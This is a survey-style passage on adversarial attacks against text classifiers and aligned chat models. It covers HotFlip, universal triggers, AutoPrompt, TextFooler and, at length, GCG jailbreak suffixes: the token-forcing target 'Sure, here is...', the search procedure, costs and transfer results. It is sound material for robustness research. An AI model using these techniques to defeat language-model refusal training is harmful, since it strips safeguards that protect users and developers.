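Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used derivatives to choose changes to text. Their main target was a classifier that reads text one character at a time. To replace character $a$ with character $b$ is to replace the vector $e_a$ with $e_b$, so the change to the input is $δ = e_b - e_a$. Putting this into the linear estimate of the loss gives

$$\text{estimated change in loss} = (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla J,$$

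where $\nabla J$ is the gradient of the loss at that position in the text. If the vectors are one-hot, $e_b - e_a$ has a 1 in $b$'s place, a −1 in $a$'s place and zeros elsewhere. The estimate is then the gradient's entry for $b$ minus its entry for $a$. Using embeddings gives the same number, because an embedding is just a one-hot vector multiplied by a table.

Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates, the current character's vector is (0, 1) and the gradient there is (2, −1). The attacker is considering three replacements:

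| Replacement | Change from (0, 1) | Estimated gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 3 |

The attacker would choose the third swap. Scoring the three swaps took three dot products and no further runs of the model. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, so the attacker can score every possible swap this way. A text of 100 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 6,900 possible swaps. Measuring their effects exactly would take 6,900 forward passes, while HotFlip estimates them all with one forward and one backward pass.

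HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of swaps. To turn "cat" into "cart", the attacker replaces the *t* with an *r* and the blank after it with a *t*. HotFlip adds up the estimates for these swaps and divides by the length of the combined change, so that an insertion does not score highly just because it alters many positions. Deletions work the same way in reverse.

### Why the estimate errs

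A swap jumps from one character's vector to another's, which is often too far for a linear estimate to be accurate. Suppose in the example the true change in loss for a move of $(d_1, d_2)$ is $2d_1 - d_2 - 1.5d_1^2$. The slope at the start is still (2, −1), so the estimates are the same. But the real gains are 0.5, 2 and 1.5, so the second replacement is now the best.

In one example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing one letter of "local" moved the classifier's vector for the word so far that its nearest neighbour among real words was "moral", and "local" was not among the five nearest. This sensitivity makes the classifier easy to fool, but also makes the effect of a swap hard to predict from the gradient.

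HotFlip mostly relies on the estimates instead of running the model on each promising swap, but it computes a new gradient after each change.

### Greedy search and beam search

To change several characters, an attacker can search greedily or use a beam search, which keeps and extends the $b$ best partly altered texts at each step instead of just one. In the film-review example near the start, the greedy attacker replaced the first word with A and got stuck at a loss of 2.0. With a beam of two and exact losses, the attacker would keep both the text with A and the text with B after the first step. Replacing the second word of the text that contains B then gives a loss of 5.0.

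HotFlip scores a sequence of changes by adding up their estimated gains, each computed on the text as it stood before that change. With a beam of width $b$ and $r$ changes, it needs about $br$ forward and $br$ backward passes, or 100 of each when $b$ and $r$ are both 10. A beam search that measured every possible swap in the 100-character text would need about 700,000 forward passes.

The attacker has to repeat HotFlip's search for every new text, because nothing learned from one example helps with the next. *White-to-Black* (2019) lists this among HotFlip's main drawbacks, so it trains a second model on HotFlip's output to generate the changes.

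### Results on characters and words

Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, with a beam width of 10, to attack a classifier that sorts news items into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, but it could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, which would be more likely to alter the meaning. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even counting only wrong answers with at least 0.9 confidence. Greedy search was less effective, especially at producing confident mistakes. With the confidence threshold at 0.5, beam search changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. People who read the altered items chose the right topic 85.71% of the time, compared with 87.49% for the originals.

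The method was also fast enough for adversarial training. This table shows the classifier's errors on unaltered text and the success rate of a beam-search attack after different kinds of training:

| Training | Error on unaltered text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With noise added to character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With black-box character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
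| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real altered text worked better than training on shifted embeddings that correspond to no text, and it slightly improved accuracy on unaltered text. But the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. To save time during training, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed one gradient per text and used it to make all the best swaps at once, in 20% of the characters, which is the text equivalent of a single large sign step. The attack they used for testing was stronger because it recomputed the gradient. They attribute most of the remaining weakness to this mismatch between the training and test attacks, which also undermined one-step training for images.

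Words are harder to attack than characters because a swap can change what the text means. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and did not replace common function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

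Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) report in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that attackers rarely allow arbitrary replacements, except of characters, because the result is often ungrammatical or means something else. TextFooler and similar attacks start from a list of likely synonyms and use no gradients.

### One trigger for many inputs

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) leaves the original text intact and adds a universal trigger, a sequence of a few tokens meant to cause the same wrong output on almost any input. The attacker puts the current trigger in front of a batch of texts, computes the loss for the target label on each, and averages the gradients at each trigger position. The attacker then uses the same swap formula with the averaged gradient, but looks for swaps that lower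 the loss. A swap with an estimated effect of +2 on one text and −4 on another has an average effect of −1, so it may still be worth making.

The clearest result with these triggers came from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding one trigger word to the second sentence reduced accuracy on the implication pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. The triggers also worked on a model whose gradients the attack had not used.

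Much of this success comes from a flaw in the dataset. Some words appear so often in contradictory pairs that models treat them as evidence of contradiction. When Wallace and colleagues added the words most strongly associated with that label, without any gradient search, one model's accuracy on implications fell below 4%. The attack had much less effect on contradictory pairs, where accuracy fell by 8 to 19 points on average.

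Unlike HotFlip's search, this one uses the formula to make a shortlist for each position, for example the 20 best tokens, and then runs the model to measure their actual losses. Testing more candidates greatly improved the attack on a sentiment classifier, as we would expect if the estimate often ranks swaps wrongly. A wider beam added little or nothing for classification, but helped substantially against a model that answers questions about a passage. Wallace and colleagues also tried moving the embeddings by small gradient steps and rounding to the nearest real token, but this converged more slowly than using the swap formula.

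The triggers are usually gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes this to updating each token separately, and cites later work that generates the whole trigger at once.

### AutoPrompt

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used almost the same search to improve the performance of BERT and RoBERTa, language models trained to fill in missing words. To classify a film review, they added a few trigger tokens and a blank after it, then read the answer from the probabilities the model assigned to words for the blank. They used the search to find trigger tokens that raised the probability of the right answers across many labelled reviews.

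At each step, AutoPrompt picks one trigger position and ranks every token $w$ in the vocabulary by $e_w \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the right answer. The formula omits the current token's term, which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every candidate at that position. In the two-coordinate example, the scores would be 1, 1 and 2 instead of 2, 2 and 3. The attack then tests the top $k$ candidates with $k$ forward passes on a separate batch and keeps the best one. With $k$ = 100, these tests take far more computation than the single gradient. Greedy Coordinate Gradient later combined gradient ranking and forward passes in a similar way.

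On a standard set of film reviews, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with an automatic prompt and 85.2% with one that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. BERT reached 82.3% and 63.2%. The automatic prompts had an advantage because the search used labelled training reviews and tried many settings over two days on eight GPUs, while the handwritten prompt was a single attempt. The best prompt for RoBERTa was a string of unrelated words that a person would be very unlikely to write.

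## TextFooler and greedy word substitution

HotFlip and AutoPrompt use gradients to choose their swaps, but an outside attacker rarely has access to gradients. An attacker who can see a classifier's output probabilities can instead measure how much each word matters by deleting it and running the classifier again. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack based on this idea.

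### How the attack works

The attacker first ranks the words by importance, which is the drop in the correct label's probability when the attacker deletes the word. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and 0.70 without the word "great". The importance of "great" is then 0.25. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the attacker also adds the rise in the new label's probability. If deleting "great" instead lowered "positive" to 0.40 and raised "negative" from 0.05 to 0.60, its importance would be 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10.

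After removing function words such as "the" from the ranking, the attacker takes the most important word and proceeds as follows:

1. List up to 50 likely synonyms, using embeddings that place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
2. Discard any synonym that is a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining synonym into the text, and discard it if a separate sentence-comparison model gives the new text too low a similarity score.
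4. Run the classifier on each text that is left. If any of them changes the label, return the one closest in meaning to the original and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the synonym that most lowers the right label's probability, and go on to the next word in the ranking.

The attacker never recomputes the ranking or reconsiders an earlier synonym, which keeps the number of queries small. For a 20-word sentence with 50 synonyms per word, the ranking takes 21 queries, including one for the original sentence, and changing four words takes at most 200 more. Since each word can stay the same or be replaced by any of its 50 synonyms, there are $51^{20}$ possible sentences, or about $10^{34}$. A greedy attacker who tested every remaining swap before each change would need up to 1,000 queries for the first change and 3,700 for all four.

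### Results on BERT

When Jin and colleagues published the attack, BERT was among the strongest text classifiers. They attacked versions of it trained for different tasks, using 1,000 test examples for each:

| Task | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
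| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

On the one-sentence reviews, the attack changed about three words on average. Fake news was the hardest task because the attack could easily make the classifier label a real article as fake, but rarely the reverse.

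The altered texts transferred only moderately well to other models. Two older kinds of network still correctly classified 84% to 85% of the IMDB reviews and 55% to 58% of the SNLI examples that had been altered to fool BERT.

### When greedy choice is provably good

A greedy search may miss a combination of swaps that only works as a whole. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) looked for classifiers on which this weakness does limited harm to the attack. They treat the attack as choosing a set $S$ of words to change, where $f(S)$ is the highest score for the target label that the attacker can reach by changing only words in $S$. Finding the best set of $m$ words is NP-hard in general, so no one knows a method that is fast for every classifier.

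The function $f$ is monotone, meaning that adding a word to $S$ never lowers it, because the attacker can always leave that word alone. It is also submodular if each added word helps less as the set grows. Formally, if $X$ is part of a larger set $Y$, and $w$ is a word outside both, then

$$f(X \cup \{w\}) - f(X) \geq f(Y \cup \{w\}) - f(Y).$$

Suppose the best set has $m$ words and scores $G$ more than the attacker's current set. Adding all $m$ words would close the gap. Under submodularity, none of them would add more later than it would now, so at least one must add $G/m$ or more now. The greedy attacker picks a word at least that good, which leaves at most $(1 - 1/m)$ of the gap. After $m$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the original gap is left, which is less than $1/e$, or about 37%. Greedy search therefore achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. With four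 words, the guarantee is about 68%, so if the best four changes would raise the target's score by 0.80, greedy search would raise it by at least about 0.55.

The film-review example with replacements A and B violates the submodularity condition. Letting the attacker change only the second word doesn't raise the highest reachable loss, because the only replacement lowers the loss. But if the attacker can already change the first word, letting them change the second as well raises the highest reachable loss by 3.0, from 2.0 to 5.0.

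The guarantee also doesn't cover TextFooler, even on a submodular classifier. The proof assumes that the attacker can compute $f(S)$ exactly, which generally means choosing all the synonyms again whenever it adds a word to the set. Four words with 50 synonyms each have about 6.8 million combinations, counting the original words. TextFooler instead keeps each synonym it chooses and ranks the words only once.

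Lei and colleagues give conditions for two simple kinds of text classifier. One is a convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's largest response. Their theorem requires that:

- the windows don't overlap;
- the weights that combine the filters' responses are not negative;
- no replacement lowers any filter's response;
- the network has no dropout (random switching-off of units) and no final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities.

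Keeping only the largest response produces diminishing returns. If a filter's largest response is 1, and two swaps in different windows would raise it to 3 and 4 respectively, the second swap adds 3 on its own but only 1 after the first.

These conditions seem too weak when two replaceable words share a window. Suppose each swap adds 1 to a window whose response is 0, while another window stays at 1.5. Neither swap alone raises the maximum, but both together raise it to 2. The argument holds if each window has only one replaceable word and that word has only one possible replacement.

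The other classifier is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates an internal state. The theorem requires that the state be a single number, that the weights on the previous state and on the output be positive, and that the activation function never decrease and be concave, meaning that its slope never increases. Under these conditions, each change has less effect the more the attacker has already raised the state. A word's best synonym also stays the same whichever other words the attacker changes, so the attacker loses nothing by choosing it early.

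Deep models need not meet any of these conditions. They have many hidden units and both positive and negative weights, and the common ReLU activation isn't concave. In a transformer such as BERT, one word can change how the model uses another, so two swaps may work only when made together.

Lei and colleagues' own attack allows for such combinations. It uses gradients to select five words at a time, then tries their replacements together. On a convolutional network for Yelp reviews, it succeeded 55.9% of the time, compared with 45.0% for greedy search that swaps one word at a time, and took about a quarter as long. But the network still used dropout during testing, so some of the small gains from single swaps were noise, which Lei and colleagues think partly explains their method's advantage.

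### Search methods on equal terms

New attacks often combine a new search method with a new list of permitted swaps, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) therefore tested several search methods on the same permitted swaps. The table shows their results on BERT with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and no limit on queries. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

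| Search method | Yelp success | Yelp queries | MR success | MR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Ranked by gradient | 53.7% | 94 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy over all swaps | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
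| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

The last two methods keep a population of 60 altered texts and combine the better ones. Excluding one outlier test, particle swarm used an average of 6.3 times as many queries as beam search, and its success rate was only 1.2% higher.

Yoo and colleagues also compared the methods at equal query budgets, up to 20,000 queries for each Yelp review and 3,000 for each shorter text. On both sets of reviews, the ranking methods did well with small budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length for greedy and beam search, but only linearly for ranking. On SNLI's short sentences, ranking by deletion didn't help enough to justify its initial queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or limited time, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

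The order in which the attack replaces words matters more than it might appear from the table. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR instead of 11.5%. But they held the share of changed words fixed, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue through the whole text. This lets a random order still succeed, but on Yelp it changed 11.2% of the words instead of 9.4%. The order also mattered more with synonyms from HowNet, another language database, where ranking by deletion succeeded on 91.9% of Yelp reviews and random order on 72.3%.

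Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular. The modest gap between greedy and beam search fits this idea, but it's weak evidence, since beam search may miss the same combinations as greedy search.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Because word swaps can change what a text means, Jin and colleagues asked people to check TextFooler's output. The judges gave the original and altered texts the same label 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI, and mostly rated the texts as similar. Jin and colleagues acknowledge some bad substitutions, such as "testify" for "show". In tasks like SNLI, replacing "kid" with "girl" can also change the right answer.

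In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider acceptable. In one example, TextFooler had replaced "riveting" with "baffling". In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. When judges had to guess which texts a computer had altered, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

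Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but made its checks stricter. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole texts, both thresholds chosen from human ratings, and rejected swaps that introduced grammar errors. The average meaning rating on the three review datasets rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate on BERT collapsed:

| Dataset | Original checks | Stricter checks |
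|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (more varied sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop came from the similarity limit on swapped words. Removing that limit raised success rates to between 52.9% and 87.1%, but removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points. TextFooler's high success rate therefore depended mainly on loose synonyms. The lower figures don't measure how often a valid adversarial example exists, because a strict filter can also reject harmless swaps and this search doesn't try every combination.

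Giving both attacks the same checks also reversed their published ranking. Jin and colleagues had reported higher success for TextFooler than for the genetic algorithm from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's original checks, the genetic algorithm succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler 91.1%. Under the stricter checks, the genetic algorithm still led, by 12.0% to 10.6%. TextFooler's advantage was that it needed far fewer queries. With the original checks, it used 77 per text, compared with 3,226 for the genetic algorithm.

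*Elephant in the Room* (2020) likewise found that most of the attacks it examined produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the original label. Such examples may also make poor training data. Jin and colleagues reported that training on TextFooler's output raised BERT's accuracy under attack on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%, but Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and found no significant change in robustness.

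### Word swaps against language-model classifiers

A developer can now build a classifier without task-specific training by giving a general language model an instruction and a text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) targets these zero-shot classifiers. Many commercial services return only a label, so an attacker can't use TextFooler's ranking, which needs probabilities.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ranks words using only the model's predicted labels. The attacker keeps a few words fixed, randomly blanks out others, and counts how often the label stays the same. In one film review, keeping "great" did not hold the label reliably enough, but keeping both "great" and "character" did. Liang and colleagues build this set of fixed words greedily, one word at a time, and note that beam search could find better sets but would need more queries. The attacker then replaces the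 words in the set with synonyms. They tested the attack with 100 queries per text on Gemma 3 and on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. They describe zero-shot models as highly vulnerable and fine-tuned models as more robust, though their attack still beat rival attacks on the fine-tuned models.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that greedy search wastes queries because fixing early swaps rules out combinations that might have worked better. Their attack starts from a randomly altered text that already fools the classifier, then repeatedly picks one of the changed words and tries another synonym. It uses a formula to accept or reject each new text based on its fluency, its closeness to the original, and how often changes at that position have coincided with a wrong label. The attack sometimes accepts a text that looks worse, and it can change any altered word again, so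 the search can escape a dead end. They report better results than earlier label-only attacks on six models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o. These three models were old by 2026, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) used a language model to propose rephrasings, split them into small edits, and found that large modern classifiers were not necessarily more robust. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) still searches for word replacements, but scores each result on both whether the label changed and how close the text stays to the original in meaning and spelling. This partly answers Morris and colleagues' objection, although an automatic similarity score can miss a change in meaning.

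TextFooler remains in use. *ZeroGAR* (2026), which tests models that classify items in a network of linked texts, uses it as the main word-level attack because edits written by a language model can be too noticeable. Certified defences such as *S-GBT* (2026) aim to prove that no combination of listed synonyms can change the label, including combinations that TextFooler never tries, but the proof does not cover synonyms missing from the list.

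## Greedy Coordinate Gradient: optimising a suffix for a language model

The text attacks described so far change a classifier's label. A chat model instead writes whole sentences, and its developers usually train it to follow instructions but refuse harmful requests. This training is often called alignment. To make such a model write something it would normally refuse, an attacker has to control many output tokens while changing only the user's part of the conversation.

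In early 2023 it was unclear whether gradient methods could do this. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two text attacks, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA uses gradients to choose token swaps, as HotFlip and AutoPrompt do, while GBDA optimises a probability distribution over the tokens at each position. Each attack could add 30 tokens, and it succeeded if the model wrote a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. When the added tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time and GBDA 16% on GPT-2, an older model without chat training. The rates were 61% and 10% on a chat version of LLaMA, and 8% and 1% on Vicuna, a LLaMA model that its developers had also fine-tuned to avoid toxic output.

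To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built tests that they knew had solutions. They looked for text after which GPT-2 nearly always writes the same token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Then they tried huge numbers of short contexts in front of that text until one produced a different token. After "The first name [", for example, "Barack" is likely to be followed by a closing bracket. The attack had to find any context that produced the rare token. ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Because these attacks miss so many known solutions, their failure against a model doesn't show that the model is robust.

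Images were much easier to attack than text. Carlini and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent on the pixels of images given to models that accept both images and text, and it produced the chosen toxic output every time. These models turn an image into vectors that the language model processes much like token embeddings, so the attack showed that some inputs to the language model produce toxic output. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would find real tokens with the same effect.

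About a month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented such an attack, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the attacker optimises to steer the model's output.

### The token-forcing loss

An attacker can't take the gradient of "the model does what I ask", so GCG uses a substitute. The attacker picks a short target text and minimises the negative log-probability that the model begins its response with it. For a prompt $x$ and target tokens $t_1, \dots, t_H$, this token-forcing loss is

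$$L(x) = -\log p(t_1, \dots, t_H \mid x) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(t_h \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{h-1}).$$

If a target has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model writes all three with probability 0.36, and the loss is 1.02. The attacker can compute the loss in one forward pass, without generating any text, by feeding in the prompt followed by the target and reading off the probability of each target token given the tokens before it.

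Suppose a cookery chatbot refuses to write verse, and a user asks it for a limerick about rain. The target would be "Sure, here is a limerick about rain". A model that has started its response this way will probably go on to write the limerick. Zou and colleagues considered using a complete answer as the target, but most requests have many acceptable answers, and a suffix built around one of them would be of little use for other requests. A target of only "Sure" is too unspecific, because a suffix such as "forget the limerick and tell a joke" would also make "Sure" more likely. Repeating the request in the target keeps the response on the subject.

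### One step of the search

GCG starts from a placeholder suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every suffix position.
2. For each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries. By HotFlip's swap formula, these should lower the loss most.
3. Draw $B$ swaps at random, each time picking a position and then a token from its shortlist.
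4. Run the model on each of the $B$ altered suffixes to find its true loss.
5. Keep the altered suffix with the lowest loss.

AutoPrompt, the earlier method by Shin and colleagues, picks one position first and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions.

In this invented example, the current suffix has a loss of 3.0, so the chatbot begins its reply with the target text about 5% of the time. The suffix has two positions, each with three shortlisted tokens.

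| Rank by gradient | Swap | Position | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | First | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 2 | B | Second | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | C | Second | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | D | First | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | E | First | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 6 | F | Second | 2.8 | 3.3 |

An attacker who relies only on the gradient chooses swap A, which raises the loss and lowers the target's probability to less than 3%. Testing all six swaps leads to C instead, which raises the probability to about 12%. AutoPrompt would also find C if it happened to pick the second position, but if it picked the first, its best option would be D. The gradient doesn't have to rank the swaps correctly, as long as the shortlist includes some good ones.

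In a real run, the attacker tests only a random sample of the shortlisted swaps. If the attacker makes 512 independent draws from 5,120 swaps, there is about a 10% chance of drawing the single best swap, but over a 99% chance of drawing at least one of the best 1%.

In Zou and colleagues' algorithm, the best swap in the batch replaces the current suffix even if it raises the loss. If the batch contained only A, E and F, the attacker would choose E, and the loss would rise from 3.0 to 3.1. This may let the search leave dead ends like the one in the film-review example. But the last suffix may not be the best one, so for their transfer tests Zou and colleagues used the suffix with the lowest loss in the whole run.

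The attacker can also look for a single suffix that works on many requests by summing their losses and gradients. Zou and colleagues got better results when they started with one request and added the next only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The sum can also include several models if they share a tokeniser, because their gradient entries then refer to the same tokens.

### What a run costs

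Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix positions and shortlisted 256 tokens for each, which gives 5,120 possible swaps per step. They tested 512 of these at each step and ran 500 steps, or 256,000 loss evaluations per suffix. Optimising one suffix for 25 requests takes up to 25 times as many, or 6.4 million, because the attacker must test each swap on every request included so far.

The run also needs 500 gradients, which add less than 1% to the computation if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. They can take a larger share of the running time, because a processor can test many swaps in parallel.

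GCG is much slower than the fast gradient sign method but much faster than testing every possible swap. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, testing every swap for a single step would take more than twice as many evaluations as GCG uses in a whole run. Later variants need less computation than GCG.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna and on Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, both with 7 billion parameters. In one test the model had to write an exact harmful string, and in the others it had to comply with a harmful request. All the attacks in the table used 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps. The PEZ attack moves the embeddings and repeatedly projects them back onto real tokens.

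| Model | Attack | Exact string | One suffix per request | One suffix for 25 requests | Same suffix on 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 2 | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama 2 | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
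| Llama 2 | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Testing swaps at every position helped little on harmful requests to Vicuna, where AutoPrompt did nearly as well. It helped much more on Llama 2 and when the attack had to make the model output an exact string.

Surprisingly, a shared suffix did better on Llama 2 than a separate suffix for each request. Optimising the shared suffix used far more computation. Using many requests may also have kept the search away from swaps that lowered the loss for only one of them.

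For the exact strings, an attack succeeded if the output matched the target. For the requests, Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, and said that judging this might require a human. Others describe Zou and colleagues' test as a search for stock refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows their procedure, lists about thirty phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal", and counts an attack as successful if none of them appears in the output. This rule would count a compliant answer containing "I cannot" as a refusal, and gibberish containing none of the phrases as a success.

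### Do the suffixes transfer?

Zou and colleagues called their suffixes universal and transferable. The last column of the table is good evidence that the suffixes were universal, in that the same one worked across different requests. The evidence that suffixes also transfer to other models is mixed.

Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, in one case adding two Guanaco models, and then tested the suffixes on other models. The success rate was close to 100% on several open models not used in the search. In the run on all four models, transfer improved during the first half and then declined while the loss stayed low. This resembles the overfitting that Dong and colleagues found in image attacks.

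Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with 13 open models. They used the same combinations of source models and optimised three suffixes on each. They judged the responses with Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, instead of checking for refusal phrases. They also subtracted the success rate without the suffix, so that a model that already complied with some requests wouldn't make the attack look more effective.

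The suffixes transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco, but the average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 Chat 7B and one version of Starling. Optimising on the more resistant models didn't help either. Suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Even suffixes optimised directly against the 13-billion-parameter model raised the success rate on it by only 4 points on average.

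Meade and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models were trained. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling were trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse responses. Vicuna and the other easy targets were only trained to imitate example responses. To test whether imitation is enough to make a model robust, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2, which had not been trained for chat, on responses written by Llama 2 Chat. Without a suffix, the fine-tuned copy gave harmful responses to 0.2% of the requests in five sets, compared with 0.0% for Llama 2 Chat. But GCG succeeded against the copy within the first few steps, while Llama 2 Chat was slow and difficult to attack.

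The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues argue that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, since most runs fail to produce one that works on most other models, but they don't deny that such suffixes exist. They also confirmed that suffixes made on imitation-trained models work on new requests, even on unrelated subjects. Zou and colleagues reported widely varying success rates on commercial chatbots of 2023, and Meade and colleagues could reproduce only part of that transfer.

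Using Vicuna as a source model may explain some of the original success. Its developers trained it on ChatGPT's responses, and Zou and colleagues note that image attacks transfer better between a model and one distilled from it than between unrelated models. Their results with Vicuna may therefore overstate how well suffixes transfer in general.

### Low loss without the intended answer

The token-forcing loss adds up the losses of all the target tokens, so it can be low even when one unlikely token stops the model from writing the target. Suppose the target has ten tokens and the model always writes the most probable next token. With one suffix, the first target token, "Sure", has a probability of 0.4, "I" has 0.6, and the other nine target tokens would be practically certain after "Sure". The loss is 0.92, but the model writes "I" and goes on to refuse. With another suffix, each of the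 ten target tokens has a probability of 0.8, so the model writes the whole target. GCG would still select the first suffix, because the second has a higher loss of 2.23.

Even a model that writes the whole target may not give the intended answer, because the loss does not depend on anything after the target. The cookery chatbot could write "Sure, here is a limerick about rain" and then explain that it only discusses food. Carlini and colleagues saw this in a few of their tests, where Vicuna wrote the toxic phrase and then said that it was joking or that the phrase was inappropriate. Their automatic check counted these as successes. The loss may also be high when the model does what the attacker wanted, for example if it begins with "Of course!" and then writes the limerick.

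Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard to check only whether each response was harmful, not whether it was relevant or useful. They also limited each response to 64 tokens.

### Unnatural text

Most GCG suffixes look like gibberish because the loss does not reward grammar or meaning. Zou and colleagues found some readable fragments, including one that seemed to be an instruction to start with "Sure". They had the impression that such fragments were more common when they optimised over several requests and models.

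Zou and colleagues argue that a strange-looking suffix matters less here than strange input does in attacks on classifiers, because no addition to a harmful request should make a model comply with it. Human testers are unlikely to come up with such strings, so GCG can expose failures they would miss. But the strangeness makes the suffixes easy to spot, for example with a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns very low probability.

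### How much the setup matters

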